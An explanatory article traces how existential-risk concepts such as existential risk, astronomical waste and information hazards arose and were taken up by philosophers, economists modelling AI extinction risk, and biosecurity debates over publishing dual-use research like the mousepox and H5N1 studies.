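# Concepts from existential-risk studies and their use in other fields

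## What is existential-risk studies, and what counts as taking up one of its concepts?

Existential-risk studies is a small academic field that examines how humanity might go extinct, or survive in a state from which its prospects could never recover. Its scholars come from philosophy, mathematics, computer science and economics, among other disciplines. They study asteroids and supervolcanoes, but give most of their attention to dangers that people create, such as nuclear war, engineered pathogens and advanced artificial intelligence. People worried about such dangers long before the field existed. Veterans of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1945, and ten years later Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein warned in a joint manifesto that nuclear war might end the human race. From 2002 on, the newer field added a set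 of named concepts meant to apply to any danger of this size, whatever its source.

### Existential risk

Most of that vocabulary goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) sorted risks by scope and intensity. Scope ranges from a single person to a local group to all of humankind, and intensity is either "endurable" or "terminal". A stolen car is personal and endurable, a genocide is local and terminal, and a thinning ozone layer is global but endurable. Existential risks are both global and terminal, and their bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

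"Terminal" covers more than death. At the personal scale, Bostrom also counted permanent severe brain injury and lifetime imprisonment. The second half of the definition applies the same idea at the global scale, where humanity could survive but lose nearly all of its potential.

Eleven years later, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) reworded the definition to cover threats of either the "premature extinction" of Earth-originating intelligent life or the permanent and drastic loss of its potential for "desirable future development". The words "premature" and "desirable" are important additions. "Premature" means before technological maturity, a level of economic productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum. "Desirable" makes clear that someone must judge which futures are worth having.

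The classification changed as well. In 2002 Bostrom had divided existential disasters into "bangs" (sudden extinction), "crunches", "shrieks" and "whimpers", and had defined all but the first by reference to a "posthuman" condition that humanity might fail to reach or might reach in a bad form. The 2013 classes are plainer:

- human extinction, before technological maturity
- permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches maturity
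- flawed realisation, in which it reaches maturity in a dismal form that nobody can put right
- subsequent ruination, in which it reaches maturity with good prospects and later loses them for good

The shortest wording comes from Toby Ord, a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford. In *The Precipice*, a book for general readers, Ord (2020) wrote of "risks that threaten the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". He named three ways this could happen: extinction, a collapse of civilisation with no recovery, and a dystopia with no way out. His wording omits technological maturity and replaces "Earth-originating intelligent life" with "humanity". The second change is smaller than it looks, since Bostrom had already used "humanity" in 2013 to include descendants who no longer belonged to the species *Homo sapiens*.

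All three wordings require the harm to be permanent. A world war fought with conventional weapons falls outside the definition, as does a Nazi-style empire that lasts a decade, because humanity could eventually recover from either. Bostrom called such events "extremely horrible" but classed them as endurable. Yet a calm and tolerably prosperous world would count as an existential catastrophe if a stable global regime permanently blocked further technological change.

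Bostrom's 2013 article justifies drawing the line there with a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit supposed that most people see a greater difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. He disagreed, because only the second war removes all the history that would have followed. Anyone who accepts this will want a separate word for the second kind of loss.

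The extinction half of the definition is easier to accept than the half about lost potential. Calling permanent stagnation a catastrophe requires a view of what humanity's potential consists in, and readers who do not share Bostrom's hopes for mature technology have little reason to accept his. For this reason, some scholars in the field now prefer to treat extinction risk separately. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves compares definitions based on extinction with broader ones and considers whether a more purely descriptive definition would work. The choice of definition affects who can use the term, since a ministry can plan against extinction without adopting a theory of the good life, which is harder to do when planning against the loss of potential.

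Finally, "risk" here depends on what people know at the time. Before the first atomic test in 1945, some physicists feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but Bostrom counted the test as the first man-made existential risk because those present could not yet rule it out. The same reasoning lets the field study dangers for which no statistics exist. It also means that the field's best-known estimates rest heavily on judgement. Bostrom, who in 2013 called estimates of a 10–20% existential risk this century fairly typical, acknowledged that they do.

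### Global catastrophic risk

The second basic term, "global catastrophic risk", is broader. Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008) admitted that it "lacks a sharp definition" and used it loosely for a risk that might seriously damage human well-being on a global scale. On this usage, existential risks are an especially severe subset of global catastrophic risks. Their edited volume, *Global Catastrophic Risks*, has chapters on subjects from comets to totalitarianism.

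The two editors gave two examples to show roughly where the category begins. A disaster that killed 10,000 people or did $10 billion of damage, such as a major earthquake, would not qualify. One that killed 10 million people or cost $10 trillion, such as an influenza pandemic, would qualify even if some region escaped unharmed. They deliberately left the range between these vague and saw no need for a precise cut-off.

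Baum (2009), reviewing the same book in *Risk Analysis*, reported that its editors define global catastrophes as events causing roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damages or more. That turns an example of something clearly inside the category into the category's lower limit. Other scholars have set much higher thresholds. Owen Cotton-Barratt and colleagues required the death of 10% of the human population in a 2016 report, and Atkinson required 25% in 1999. With about eight billion people alive, those thresholds are 800 million and two billion deaths, or 80 and 200 times the lower limit that Baum reported. Two documents can therefore use "global catastrophic risk" to refer to quite different events.

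Global catastrophes have happened many times, judging by the examples Bostrom and Cirkovic gave in 2008, which included the Black Death, the Taiping Rebellion, the Spanish flu and the two world wars, among others. Nobody has observed an existential catastrophe, and nobody could learn from one afterwards. The broader term, "global catastrophe", is therefore easier to use for insurers, emergency planners and others who work from past losses. Using it also requires fewer philosophical commitments. Bostrom and Cirkovic conceded that how much worse an existential catastrophe would be depends on "controversial issues in value theory", above all on how much weight the lives of possible future people deserve.

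### The institutes and the list of concepts

Two university centres gave the field its institutional base. The Future of Humanity Institute opened at Oxford in 2005 with Bostrom as director, and the university closed it on 16 April 2024. In a parting statement, the institute blamed "administrative headwinds" in the Faculty of Philosophy, which had frozen its hiring and fundraising from 2020. The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge in 2012, and it still operates there.

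The concept of existential risk is three years older than the Oxford institute that sometimes gets credit for it, and Bostrom was at Yale when the 2002 paper came out. Tom Ough's magazine account, *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, nevertheless introduces the institute as the centre that "brought us the concept of existential risk". The institute did try to make concepts that other people would use. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), a history by one of its long-serving researchers, describes the aim as finding neglected questions, inventing the conceptual tools to work on them and then, with luck, handing the topic to others. By that standard, the use of its concepts elsewhere is a fair test of the institute's work.

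| Concept | First appeared | Meaning in brief |
|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | 2002 | A risk of extinction or of permanently and drastically losing humanity's future potential |
| Differential technological development | 2002 | Speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones |
| Astronomical waste | 2003 | The value lost if the vast number of lives that space settlement could support never exist or are delayed |
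| Information hazard | Draft 2009, article 2011 | A risk from spreading true information |
| Unilateralist's curse | Draft 2013, article 2016 | When any one of several well-meaning agents can act alone, a harmful act happens too often |
| Vulnerable world hypothesis | Draft 2018, article 2019 | Continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless policing and global governance change greatly |
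| Existential security | 2020 | A state in which existential risk is low and stays low, or a security policy that protects humankind as a whole |

Bostrom wrote or co-wrote the source of every entry except the last. The dates are less exact than the table suggests, because drafts circulated online for one to three years before the journals printed them. An outside reader could therefore have picked up the idea of an information hazard in 2009. For existential security, 2020 is the date of the first detailed account, by Ord. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What is existential security*, reports that a web search shortly before Ord's book came out found only one relevant earlier use of the phrase, in a 2018 interview with the philosopher William MacAskill.

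### Four grades of uptake

Uptake means the use of a concept by people outside existential-risk studies. It can range from a footnote to a legal duty, so it helps to distinguish four grades of uptake.

1. An outside author cites the source. Baum's review is an early case: a geographer explaining the 2008 book, by name, to professional risk analysts.
2. An outside author uses the word without the source. An insurer's report that warned of "global catastrophic risk" and cited nobody from the field would be an example.
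3. The argument shapes a decision. Journal editors who cut the methods from a virology paper because the reasoning about information hazards had persuaded them would be an example, whether or not they used the term.
4. An institution writes the idea into a rule. A legislature that defined existential risk in a statute and ordered an agency to assess it would be an example.

The order follows practical consequence, but a concept doesn't have to pass through every stage in turn. A legislature can define a term without citing anyone or weighing the argument behind it. A work can also cite an idea while changing it, as Baum's handling of the 10 million deaths shows. The more important forms of uptake are generally harder to measure. Anyone with a database can count citations, but when an argument changes a decision, there may be no public record of it.

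### Why a good fit proves little

A practice can match a concept without having come from it, and the most tempting mistake in this kind of study is to credit the concept anyway. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard urged colleagues in several countries not to publish their results on nuclear fission, because he feared that Germany would build a bomb. He was acting on what Bostrom would call an information hazard seventy years later. In 1974 a group of American molecular biologists under Paul Berg asked researchers everywhere to suspend certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until someone had assessed the hazards. Their request resembles the part of differential technological development that calls for slowing dangerous technologies, but they made it 28 years before Bostrom proposed that concept. Szilard and Berg arrived at these practices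 by thinking about the dangers they faced, and later scientists and officials can do the same.

Dates alone cannot always show whether a field took up a concept, because a practice that begins after the concept appears may share a cause with it. Bostrom's 2002 paper discusses an experiment in which Australian researchers, who were trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice, produced a mousepox virus that killed every unvaccinated animal and then published their work in the open literature. Biosecurity specialists could discuss the same experiment, so if they came to favour restraint in publishing, the mousepox paper could explain the change even if Bostrom's paper had no influence on them.

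Ideas can also pass from other fields into existential-risk studies. The Stern Review, the British government's 2006 report on the economics of climate change, built a 0.1% yearly chance of human extinction into its discount rate, the rate at which it marked down future benefits. Over a century that compounds to about 9.5%. Economists have their own reason to include such a term, since benefits are worth less if there may be nobody left to receive them. The citation that connects the two literatures was also made by Bostrom, who cited Stern in 2013 as one estimate of the risk. The Review may therefore not be a case of uptake, even though it resembles the third grade in putting a number on extinction that affects its conclusions.

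Footnotes, drafting records and officials' own accounts of what they had read are stronger evidence. Where none of these exists, distinctive wording helps. A text about outcomes that "permanently and drastically curtail" humanity's potential very probably derives from Bostrom's definition, but one that only mentions catastrophe could have many other sources.

Personal contact is harder to trace. Ord has advised the UK Prime Minister's Office, the World Economic Forum and the AI company DeepMind, but advice given in a meeting leaves no citation, so counting citations will miss some influence. Such contact also makes it harder to separate insiders from outsiders. If a scholar from the field drafts a passage and a government issues it, the government has taken up the idea, but this is weaker evidence that the idea persuaded anyone there than if officials had sought it out themselves.

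## What is the astronomical waste argument, and who outside the field has used it?

Astronomical waste is the value lost when space settlement fails or comes late. It underlies the field's best-known case for ranking existential risk above other problems, which Bostrom (2003) made in *Astronomical Waste*, published in the philosophy journal *Utilitas*. The article recommends prioritizing safety over speed, although its opening appears to argue for developing technology as fast as possible.

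### Lives lost per second

Bostrom argues that an advanced civilisation could support people with the energy of stars, which now goes unused. Every delay in settling space therefore means that some people who could have lived never will. To estimate how many, Bostrom took the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, to contain about 10¹³ stars, and made two different assumptions about who might live there.

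The first assumption is that people could exist as computer simulations. A planet-sized computer powered by one star might perform 10⁴² operations per second, and a human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷, so each star could run 10²⁵ minds at once, and the supercluster 10³⁸. The second assumption does not rely on digital minds and supposes that an average star could sustain 10¹⁰ biological humans. The losses below assume that a life lasts about a century.

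| Who the future people are | Lives lost per century of delay | Lives lost per second of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated minds | about 10³⁸ | about 10²⁹ |
| Biological humans | about 10²³ | over 10¹³ (ten trillion) |

Bostrom also mentioned Milan Cirkovic's higher estimate of at least 10⁴⁶ lives per century, but disliked its assumption that a civilisation could use all the lost energy. He thought the exact figures didn't matter as long as they were huge.

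Counting lost future lives as lost value requires some moral premises. The lives must be worth living, and their absence must count as a loss. Value must also add up across people, so that one person's happiness counts no less because billions of others are happy too. Finally, value must not shrink merely because it comes later. Total utilitarianism, the view that people should maximise the sum of well-being, meets all these conditions. So would a view on which friendship or noble character also has value, provided that value adds up in the same way.

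### Why safety outweighs speed

So far the argument favours settling the supercluster quickly, since doing so one second sooner would add 10²⁹ lives. Bostrom then considered the possibility that humanity never settles it.

Suppose the usable future lasts a billion years and each year is equally valuable. Raising the probability of reaching that future by one percentage point adds 1% of its value, or ten million years' worth. A delay of ten million years would lose the same amount. Bostrom estimated that reducing the risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of "over 10 million years", because galaxies last for billions of years. A delay of one century loses a ten-millionth of the total, so cutting the risk by one hundred-thousandth of a percentage point would make up for it. He concluded that a utilitarian can replace "maximise expected utility" with "minimise existential risk", which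 is similar to his "maxipok" rule.

The number of lives does not affect the result of this calculation, because it multiplies both the loss from delay and the gain in safety. The comparison comes out the same with 10¹³ lives a second as with 10²⁹, and depends only on the length of the future. The number of lives matters when someone compares existential risk with a different cause, such as malaria, and most of the later disputes concern that comparison.

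Bostrom thought that the conclusion could hold under "some degree" of discounting, but it cannot hold under much. At a constant 3% a year, a rate that American regulators use, a one-percentage-point increase in the chance of survival would justify only about four months of delay.

The meaning of "astronomical waste" has changed since 2003, when Bostrom used it for the value lost through delay, which he judged the lesser concern. The EA Forum's reference entry *Astronomical waste* notes that later writers usually mean the value lost through extinction or failed expansion, and suggests calling that "astronomical stakes" instead.

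### If only existing people count

Many philosophers deny that it is a loss when a possible life never begins. On a "person-affecting" view, an outcome is bad only if it is bad for somebody who exists or will exist anyway, so leaving solar systems empty harms no one. Bostrom discussed this view in the same article. Under it, extinction would matter because it would take an average of about 40 years of life from each of the six billion people alive in 2003. He considered that loss roughly comparable in scale to world poverty or disease, so preventing extinction would be one very important cause among several.

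Nick Bostrom tried to recover a stronger version of the argument by suggesting that some people now alive might live to enjoy the settled universe if medicine could halt ageing. He thought it overconfident to put the chance below 1%, and 1% of an astronomically large benefit could still be astronomical. But in this version the speed of technological progress matters again, because people who hope to be there in person must weigh the risk of a catastrophe against the risk of dying of old age first.

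A more secure reply is that, even without the astronomical numbers, the deaths of everyone alive are reason enough to act. Most person-affecting views can accept this, but it doesn't support the claim that existential risk outranks everything else.

### Small chances of enormous value

In 2013 Bostrom considered a future confined to Earth, with 10¹⁶ lives still to come, and calculated that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least a hundred million lives. Critics call this kind of reasoning "fanaticism", because any scheme with a minuscule chance of affecting the far future can outrank one that is certain to save lives today. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew objects to the decision rule, which is to maximise expected value. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, he argues that even someone who accepts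 all of Bostrom's values may instead use a rule that gives extra weight to worse outcomes. Under such a rule, the possibility that a very long future would be full of misery can count heavily against survival.

Defenders can answer the charge of fanaticism by denying that the chances are minuscule. If existential risk this century is 10–20%, the range Bostrom called typical, a programme that removed a tenth of it would raise the odds of survival by one or two percentage points. People insure against smaller risks. This answer works better for governments than for individual donors, whose effect on the odds may be one in a billion. It doesn't address Pettigrew's objection, which is about bad futures and would remain even if the probabilities were large.

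### Thorstad's case that the stakes are smaller

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts total utilitarianism and expected value for the sake of argument but disputes the size of the stakes. His simplest model, in *High risk, low reward*, gives every century the same value *v* and the same risk of extinction *r*, so surviving this century has an expected value of *v/r*. With a 20% risk per century, that is the value of five centuries. An action that cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* raises the chance of survival by *f × r*, so its value is *f × r × v/r*, or *f × v*. This value doesn't depend on the level of risk, and even eliminating this century's risk would be worth only one century of human life. With a 20% risk in every century, raising the chance of survival by one percentage point would be worth about five years of delay, compared with Bostrom's figure of ten million years.

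In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) applied similar corrections to published estimates. Bostrom's estimate of 10¹⁶ future lives assumed that humanity lasts another billion years. To have even a one in a hundred million chance of lasting that long, humanity would need to keep the risk in each century below about two in a million, roughly 100,000 times lower than 20%. Demography lowers the estimates further. Thorstad cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears that only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born if fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman.

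Thorstad's most practical example is a 2017 study by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie. They imagined spending $250 billion to cut the risk of biological catastrophe by 1%, in a world whose population would otherwise stay at ten billion for a million years. Under the middle of their three estimates of that risk, each year of life saved would cost $18 to $50. When Thorstad added a 20% risk of extinction per century from all causes, the cost rose to between $7,100 and $20,000. When he also assumed that the spending would reduce risk only in the present century, it rose to between $35,000 and $100,000. The best global health charities save a year of life for about $100.

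All of this depends on risk staying high forever. If it drops to a very low level once humanity has survived a dangerous period, most of the lost value returns. Thorstad considers this his opponents' best reply but finds the evidence for it weak. But his opponents need only a modest chance that it is true. A commenter on the EA Forum post *Extinction risk and longtermism* complains that academic critics of longtermism, including Thorstad, pay too little attention to uncertainty about which model is right. This uncertainty has a large effect. If there is a 1% chance that risk falls after this century to one in a million per century, cutting this century's 20% risk by a tenth is worth about 200 centuries of human life, compared with a tenth of one century in the constant-risk model. Thorstad would have to put the chance of such a fall at about one in 20,000 to bring the figure down to one century.

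That is a good reply, but nearly all the value now comes from a scenario that its defenders may think unlikely. A commenter on the forum version of *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* observed that Thorstad disputes assumptions about future risk and population but not the moral arithmetic. On that reading, the value of preventing extinction depends on a forecast that nobody knows how to make with confidence.

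### Philosophers and cost-benefit analysts

Moral philosophy has taken up the argument more than any other discipline. *High risk, low reward*, which cites the 2003 article, was written for *Philosophy and Public Affairs*, a leading ethics journal, and Pettigrew works on decision theory more generally. Some of this work is still close to the field, since Thorstad wrote *Three mistakes* at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, a neighbour of Bostrom's institute. This uptake is by citation, the first grade.

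Millett and Snyder-Beattie brought the argument closer to policy by counting all the future life-years that a catastrophe would prevent and comparing the cost of saving each one with the tens of thousands of dollars that governments commonly pay. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, advise against combining these two methods, because a government that funded every measure that future lives could justify would spend far more than its citizens would accept. It might raise taxes and cut pensions and medical care for a minuscule reduction in risk, and voters would remove it. Shulman and Thornley are sympathetic to longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, and they address their advice to people who share that sympathy.

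Their alternative counts only deaths among Americans who are alive now or soon to be born. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least five billion people, far more than the 10 million in Baum's reading. Using Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war, they put the risk at 17% or more over a century and about 1.85% over a decade. They propose a ten-year package of measures, including vaccine development, disease surveillance and AI safety research, that would cost less than $400 billion. They assume it would cut the decade's risk by 0.1 percentage points.

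The calculation then follows ordinary American practice:

1. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people, so the package lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points.
2. Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
3. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. Discounted at 7% a year for ten years, the benefit is $646 billion.

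About $517 billion of this would go to Americans already alive in 2025. Under assumptions that Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic, including a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

The accounting is conservative, but the estimate of how much the package would reduce risk is a judgement. Shulman and Thornley defend it by claiming that, across many worlds like ours, the package would avert a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. On their strictest assumptions, the package breaks even if it cuts risk by about 0.06 percentage points, so an estimate only modestly too high would overturn the result. Their case for pandemic preparation is firmer, because diseases as bad as Covid-19 have appeared about once a century and would justify that part of the spending even without forecasting an unprecedented disaster.

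Shulman and Thornley still see a role for longtermists in persuading the public. Cost-benefit analysis can include what citizens will pay to honour their moral commitments. If Americans would each pay $5 a year for the sake of the distant future, the government could justify spending $1.65 billion a year on refuges where survivors could wait out a catastrophe. Public opinion seems open to change. In one survey Shulman and Thornley cite, the share of people who judged extinction uniquely bad, compared with near-extinction, rose from 23% to 50% when researchers prompted them to consider long-term consequences.

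### Economists on AI and extinction

Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford, asked how much extinction risk a society should accept in return for the wealth AI might bring. In the first model of Jones (2023), *The A.I. Dilemma*, which *American Economic Review: Insights* published in 2024, AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times what a person consumes in a year. A 1% risk is therefore equivalent to losing 6% of consumption, so the 10% gain is worth it. At a 2% risk, the loss rises to 12%, which is more than the gain, and society should stop using AI at once.

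As people grow richer, life becomes more valuable relative to consumption, and eventually running the AI is no longer worth the risk of extinction. When that happens depends on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls, which economists express with a parameter, γ. If γ is 1, society should run the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one in three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, it should stop after four and a half years, having accepted a 4% chance.

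In a second model, the danger comes all at once. The table gives the highest risk of extinction worth accepting, first for an AI that raises growth to 10% a year and then for one that delivers infinite consumption immediately. "Longer lives" means that the AI also halves the death rate.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
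| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 2 or 3, unlimited wealth hardly changes the answer, because the benefit anyone can get from consumption is limited. Longer life changes the answer a great deal, because it is measured in the same units as the risk of death.

Jones also tried lowering the discount rate, which gives the future more weight. If the risky technology does not lengthen lives, the acceptable risk falls towards zero along with the discount rate, which agrees with Bostrom's 2003 conclusion. The acceptable risk rises above 90% if people would live longer, because every later generation would also benefit from the lower death rate. Whether concern for the far future favours caution therefore depends on whether the technology would also improve the lives of later generations.

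These models borrow less from Bostrom than their subject suggests. Jones uses the concept of existential risk but not the astronomical waste argument. The 2023 paper cites Bostrom's work from 2002 and 2014 but not *Astronomical Waste*, and credits the effect of low discounting to a book by MacAskill. More importantly, it treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of people. Parfit meant his thought experiment to show that those outcomes differ enormously. Jones acknowledges that many people share that instinct and that it could justify more caution.

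His later work relies even less on the welfare of future generations. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the roughly $10 million at which American policymakers value a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. The United States in effect gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Jones found that in most of the scenarios he modelled, spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk is justified even if future generations are given no weight.

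### Bostrom's 2026 paper

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) works through the case for people already alive. He compares building AI far beyond human ability to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal. The condition is mortality, and 170,000 people die each day. In his simplest model, people live an average of 40 more years without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, assuming it would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. Launching it at once then raises life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%, since 3% of 1,400 is about 40.

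That threshold applies when the only options are launching now and never launching. If waiting can make the technology safer, the best choice in the models is often to delay by months or a few years, or longer if people discount the future or dislike risking their lives. For many settings, Bostrom advises reaching the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment, when researchers can study the actual system and safety is improving fastest.

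The 2026 paper justifies a much shorter delay for the sake of safety than the 2003 article did. With 40 years of life expectancy, about 2.5% of people die in each year of waiting, so one percentage point of safety is worth a delay of roughly five months. For the total utilitarian of the 2003 article, it was worth ten million years. The logic is the same, since the 2003 article already said that someone concerned only with existing people would have to balance speed against safety. The 2026 paper does that calculation, leaving out the future generations who dominated the original argument.

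Bostrom does not present this as his overall view. In a LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he wrote that he would not argue that the person-affecting stance is correct, only that it might form part of a more plausible view. According to a note at the top of the paper's forum version, he had planned to analyse the impersonal case too, but left it for later work that "might never get done". Some readers doubt that people who repeat the paper's conclusions will include these qualifications. The statistician Olle Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he calls "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

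### Government documents

No government document appears to rest on the astronomical waste argument. Standard American cost-benefit analysis leaves little room for it, because agencies value lives by what living citizens will pay to reduce their own risks, and then discount later benefits. The Stern Review comes closest, because its discount rate accounts for the possibility of extinction. But the Review treats that possibility as a reason to give future benefits less weight, while Bostrom treats it as a reason to protect the future more urgently.

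## What is an information hazard, and how did biosecurity adopt the idea?

Unlike astronomical waste, which has left no visible mark on government rules, the term "information hazard" appears in a July 2026 American policy that cuts off federal money for certain experiments on pathogens. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) introduced the term as part of a general catalogue of the ways knowledge can hurt people. Biosecurity, the effort to keep dangerous organisms and knowledge about them from people who would misuse them, adopted one part of that catalogue.

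### The definition and the two classifications

An information hazard is a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". Bostrom left out false information because the ways it hurts people are mostly obvious, as when it convinces them that a carcinogenic drug is safe. The harms of true information get less scrutiny because most people presume that more of it is better. He also left out harm from commands, such as a dictator's order to invade, because it doesn't come from telling anyone a fact. Whether information is a hazard depends on point of view, since a tip about a criminal's whereabouts is hazardous to the criminal but helps the police.

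Bostrom listed six ways in which information passes between people, each with its own hazard:

- data: specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon
- idea: a general notion whose details a capable person could work out alone, such as using nuclear fission to make a bomb
- attention: a pointer to something already public, as when experts talk so much about defending against viruses that an enemy decides viruses are worth a look
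- template: an example that people copy, such as a bad role model
- signalling: an act that reveals something about the person performing it, as when able scholars shun a subject that attracts cranks for fear of looking like cranks themselves
- evocation: a manner of telling that does harm the bare facts would not, such as a vivid account that stirs up feelings a dry one would leave alone

A second classification sorts hazards by their effects. It has six groups and more than twenty named types.

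| Effect | One of Bostrom's examples |
|---|---|
| Adversarial risks | A rival state copies a new weapon and turns it on the inventor |
| Risks to social organisation and markets | Buyers of health insurance learn their genetic risks while insurers cannot, so premiums rise and healthier people drop out |
| Risks of irrationality and error | A recovering alcoholic reads a vivid description of a fine wine |
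| Risks to valuable states and activities | A football fan hears the score before watching the recording |
| Risks from information technology | A database works as designed, and a later government uses it against its opponents |
| Risks from development | Basic research in physics leads to nuclear weapons |

The term "information hazard" covers both a football score and a pathogen's genome, so it gives little guidance on what to do about either. Bostrom intended only to provide a vocabulary. He chose not to estimate how common or serious the harms are, or to weigh them against the benefits of information, although he thought policymakers would have to do both. He wrote that in many cases the best response is to carry on as if the hazard did not exist.

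The article ends by describing two attitudes without choosing between them. A society could decide which fields of knowledge to promote and which to impede, with help from outsiders, since scholars tend to favour their own field. Or it could defend free inquiry without exceptions. Bostrom observed that the best reason for the second attitude may itself be an information hazard, because each convenient exception weakens the habit of telling the truth.

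Trying to suppress information is also risky. Someone looking for ways to do harm has a vast number of possibilities to search, and a clumsy attempt to hide one of them shows him where to look. Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban *Spycatcher*, a memoir by Peter Wright that Bostrom calls "rather dull", and the attempt made it a bestseller. Bostrom also quotes Arthur Kantrowitz, who wrote about secrecy and national security, on why insiders are poor judges of what to conceal. Their status comes from their access to secrets, so they have a personal reason to think publication dangerous.

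### What biosecurity already had

Biologists had by then been arguing for years about dangerous publications, mostly under the heading of dual-use research, which is done for good ends but has results that could also do serious harm. American policy strongly favoured openness. Under a directive that President Reagan signed in 1985, the products of fundamental research were to stay unrestricted as far as possible. In 2004 the National Research Council acknowledged some case for government censorship, but concluded that it would slow biology too much and that scientists should govern themselves. *Reconciling Regulation with Scientific Autonomy in Dual-use Research* (Evans, Selgelid and Simpson, 2022) traces what followed.

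The US government set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity in 2005. Almost at once the board had to consider a paper, already accepted by the journal *Science*, on the reconstruction of the influenza virus that killed 50 to 100 million people in 1918. The board voted unanimously for publication. *Science*'s editor-in-chief, Donald Kennedy, said that he would have published it even if the vote had gone the other way. So before Bostrom's article appeared, the United States had a name for the problem, a list of seven kinds of "experiments of concern" and an expert board, but nobody had clear authority to stop a paper from being published.

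### From organisms to information

Lewis, Millett and colleagues brought Bostrom's term into this debate in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (2018), published in *Risk Analysis*. Four of the five authors worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford. The fifth, Gigi Gronvall, is an immunologist and biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins.

Lewis and colleagues complained that biosecurity still concentrated on physical material while information was becoming the greater worry. American dual-use rules at the time applied only to work that fell under one of the seven experiments of concern and used an organism from a short official list. Such a list suits things that a laboratory can count and lock in a freezer, but they gave several reasons why it suits information badly.

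Biological knowledge rarely divides into safe and dangerous. An account of how a common drug works could help someone trying to defeat it, and an alarming result could prompt a government to prepare. Knowledge also accumulates in small steps, so it is hard to say which paper made it dangerous. The danger also depends on who might read the paper. Publishing something easy to discover does little harm if the only likely enemies are a few sophisticated states, which know it already or soon will, but if the likely enemies are numerous and unskilled, it could help many of them past an obstacle that would have stopped them.

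Few of the people who produce hazardous information would misuse it, but their careers depend on publishing. Funders increasingly require them to make data public, and universities rarely grant tenure for unpublished work. Once a worrying result exists, the government can classify it or apply export controls, but critics consider both tools ill-suited to biology.

Lewis and colleagues also gave real examples of what Bostrom had called attention hazards, though they did not use the term. When Western powers publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva Protocol, Japan took this as a sign that the weapons were useful and began developing its own. Al-Qaeda started its bioterror programme after noticing how much bioterrorism worried the United States.

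### Three decisions about publication

The Australian mousepox experiment, which Bostrom had discussed in 2002, is the earliest of their three cases. Ronald Jackson, Ian Ramshaw and their colleagues found that their modified virus killed even mice vaccinated against the ordinary virus. Mousepox is a relative of smallpox, so readers could infer that a similar change might make the smallpox vaccine ineffective.

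The Australian government judged it safer to publish the paper, largely because another laboratory might otherwise make such a change to a contagious virus without foreseeing the result, and it came out in 2001. Critics held that this kind of information could only endanger people. Another group at the same institution wrote that the result had been predictable and the experiment should never have begun. Other experts thought the paper was useful because it showed that vaccines alone might not stop a modified smallpox virus, which encouraged work on antiviral drugs.

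The influenza case involved far more people. In September 2011 the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference in Malta that his team had made H5N1 bird flu contagious between mammals in the laboratory. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who worked in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had reached a similar result by a different method. H5N1 rarely infects people, but by early 2018 it had killed 454 of the 860 people with laboratory-confirmed infections, or 53%. (Lewis and colleagues give 58%, which does not match their own figures.) The 1918 virus killed about 2.5%. The laboratory strains were less deadly, at least in ferrets.

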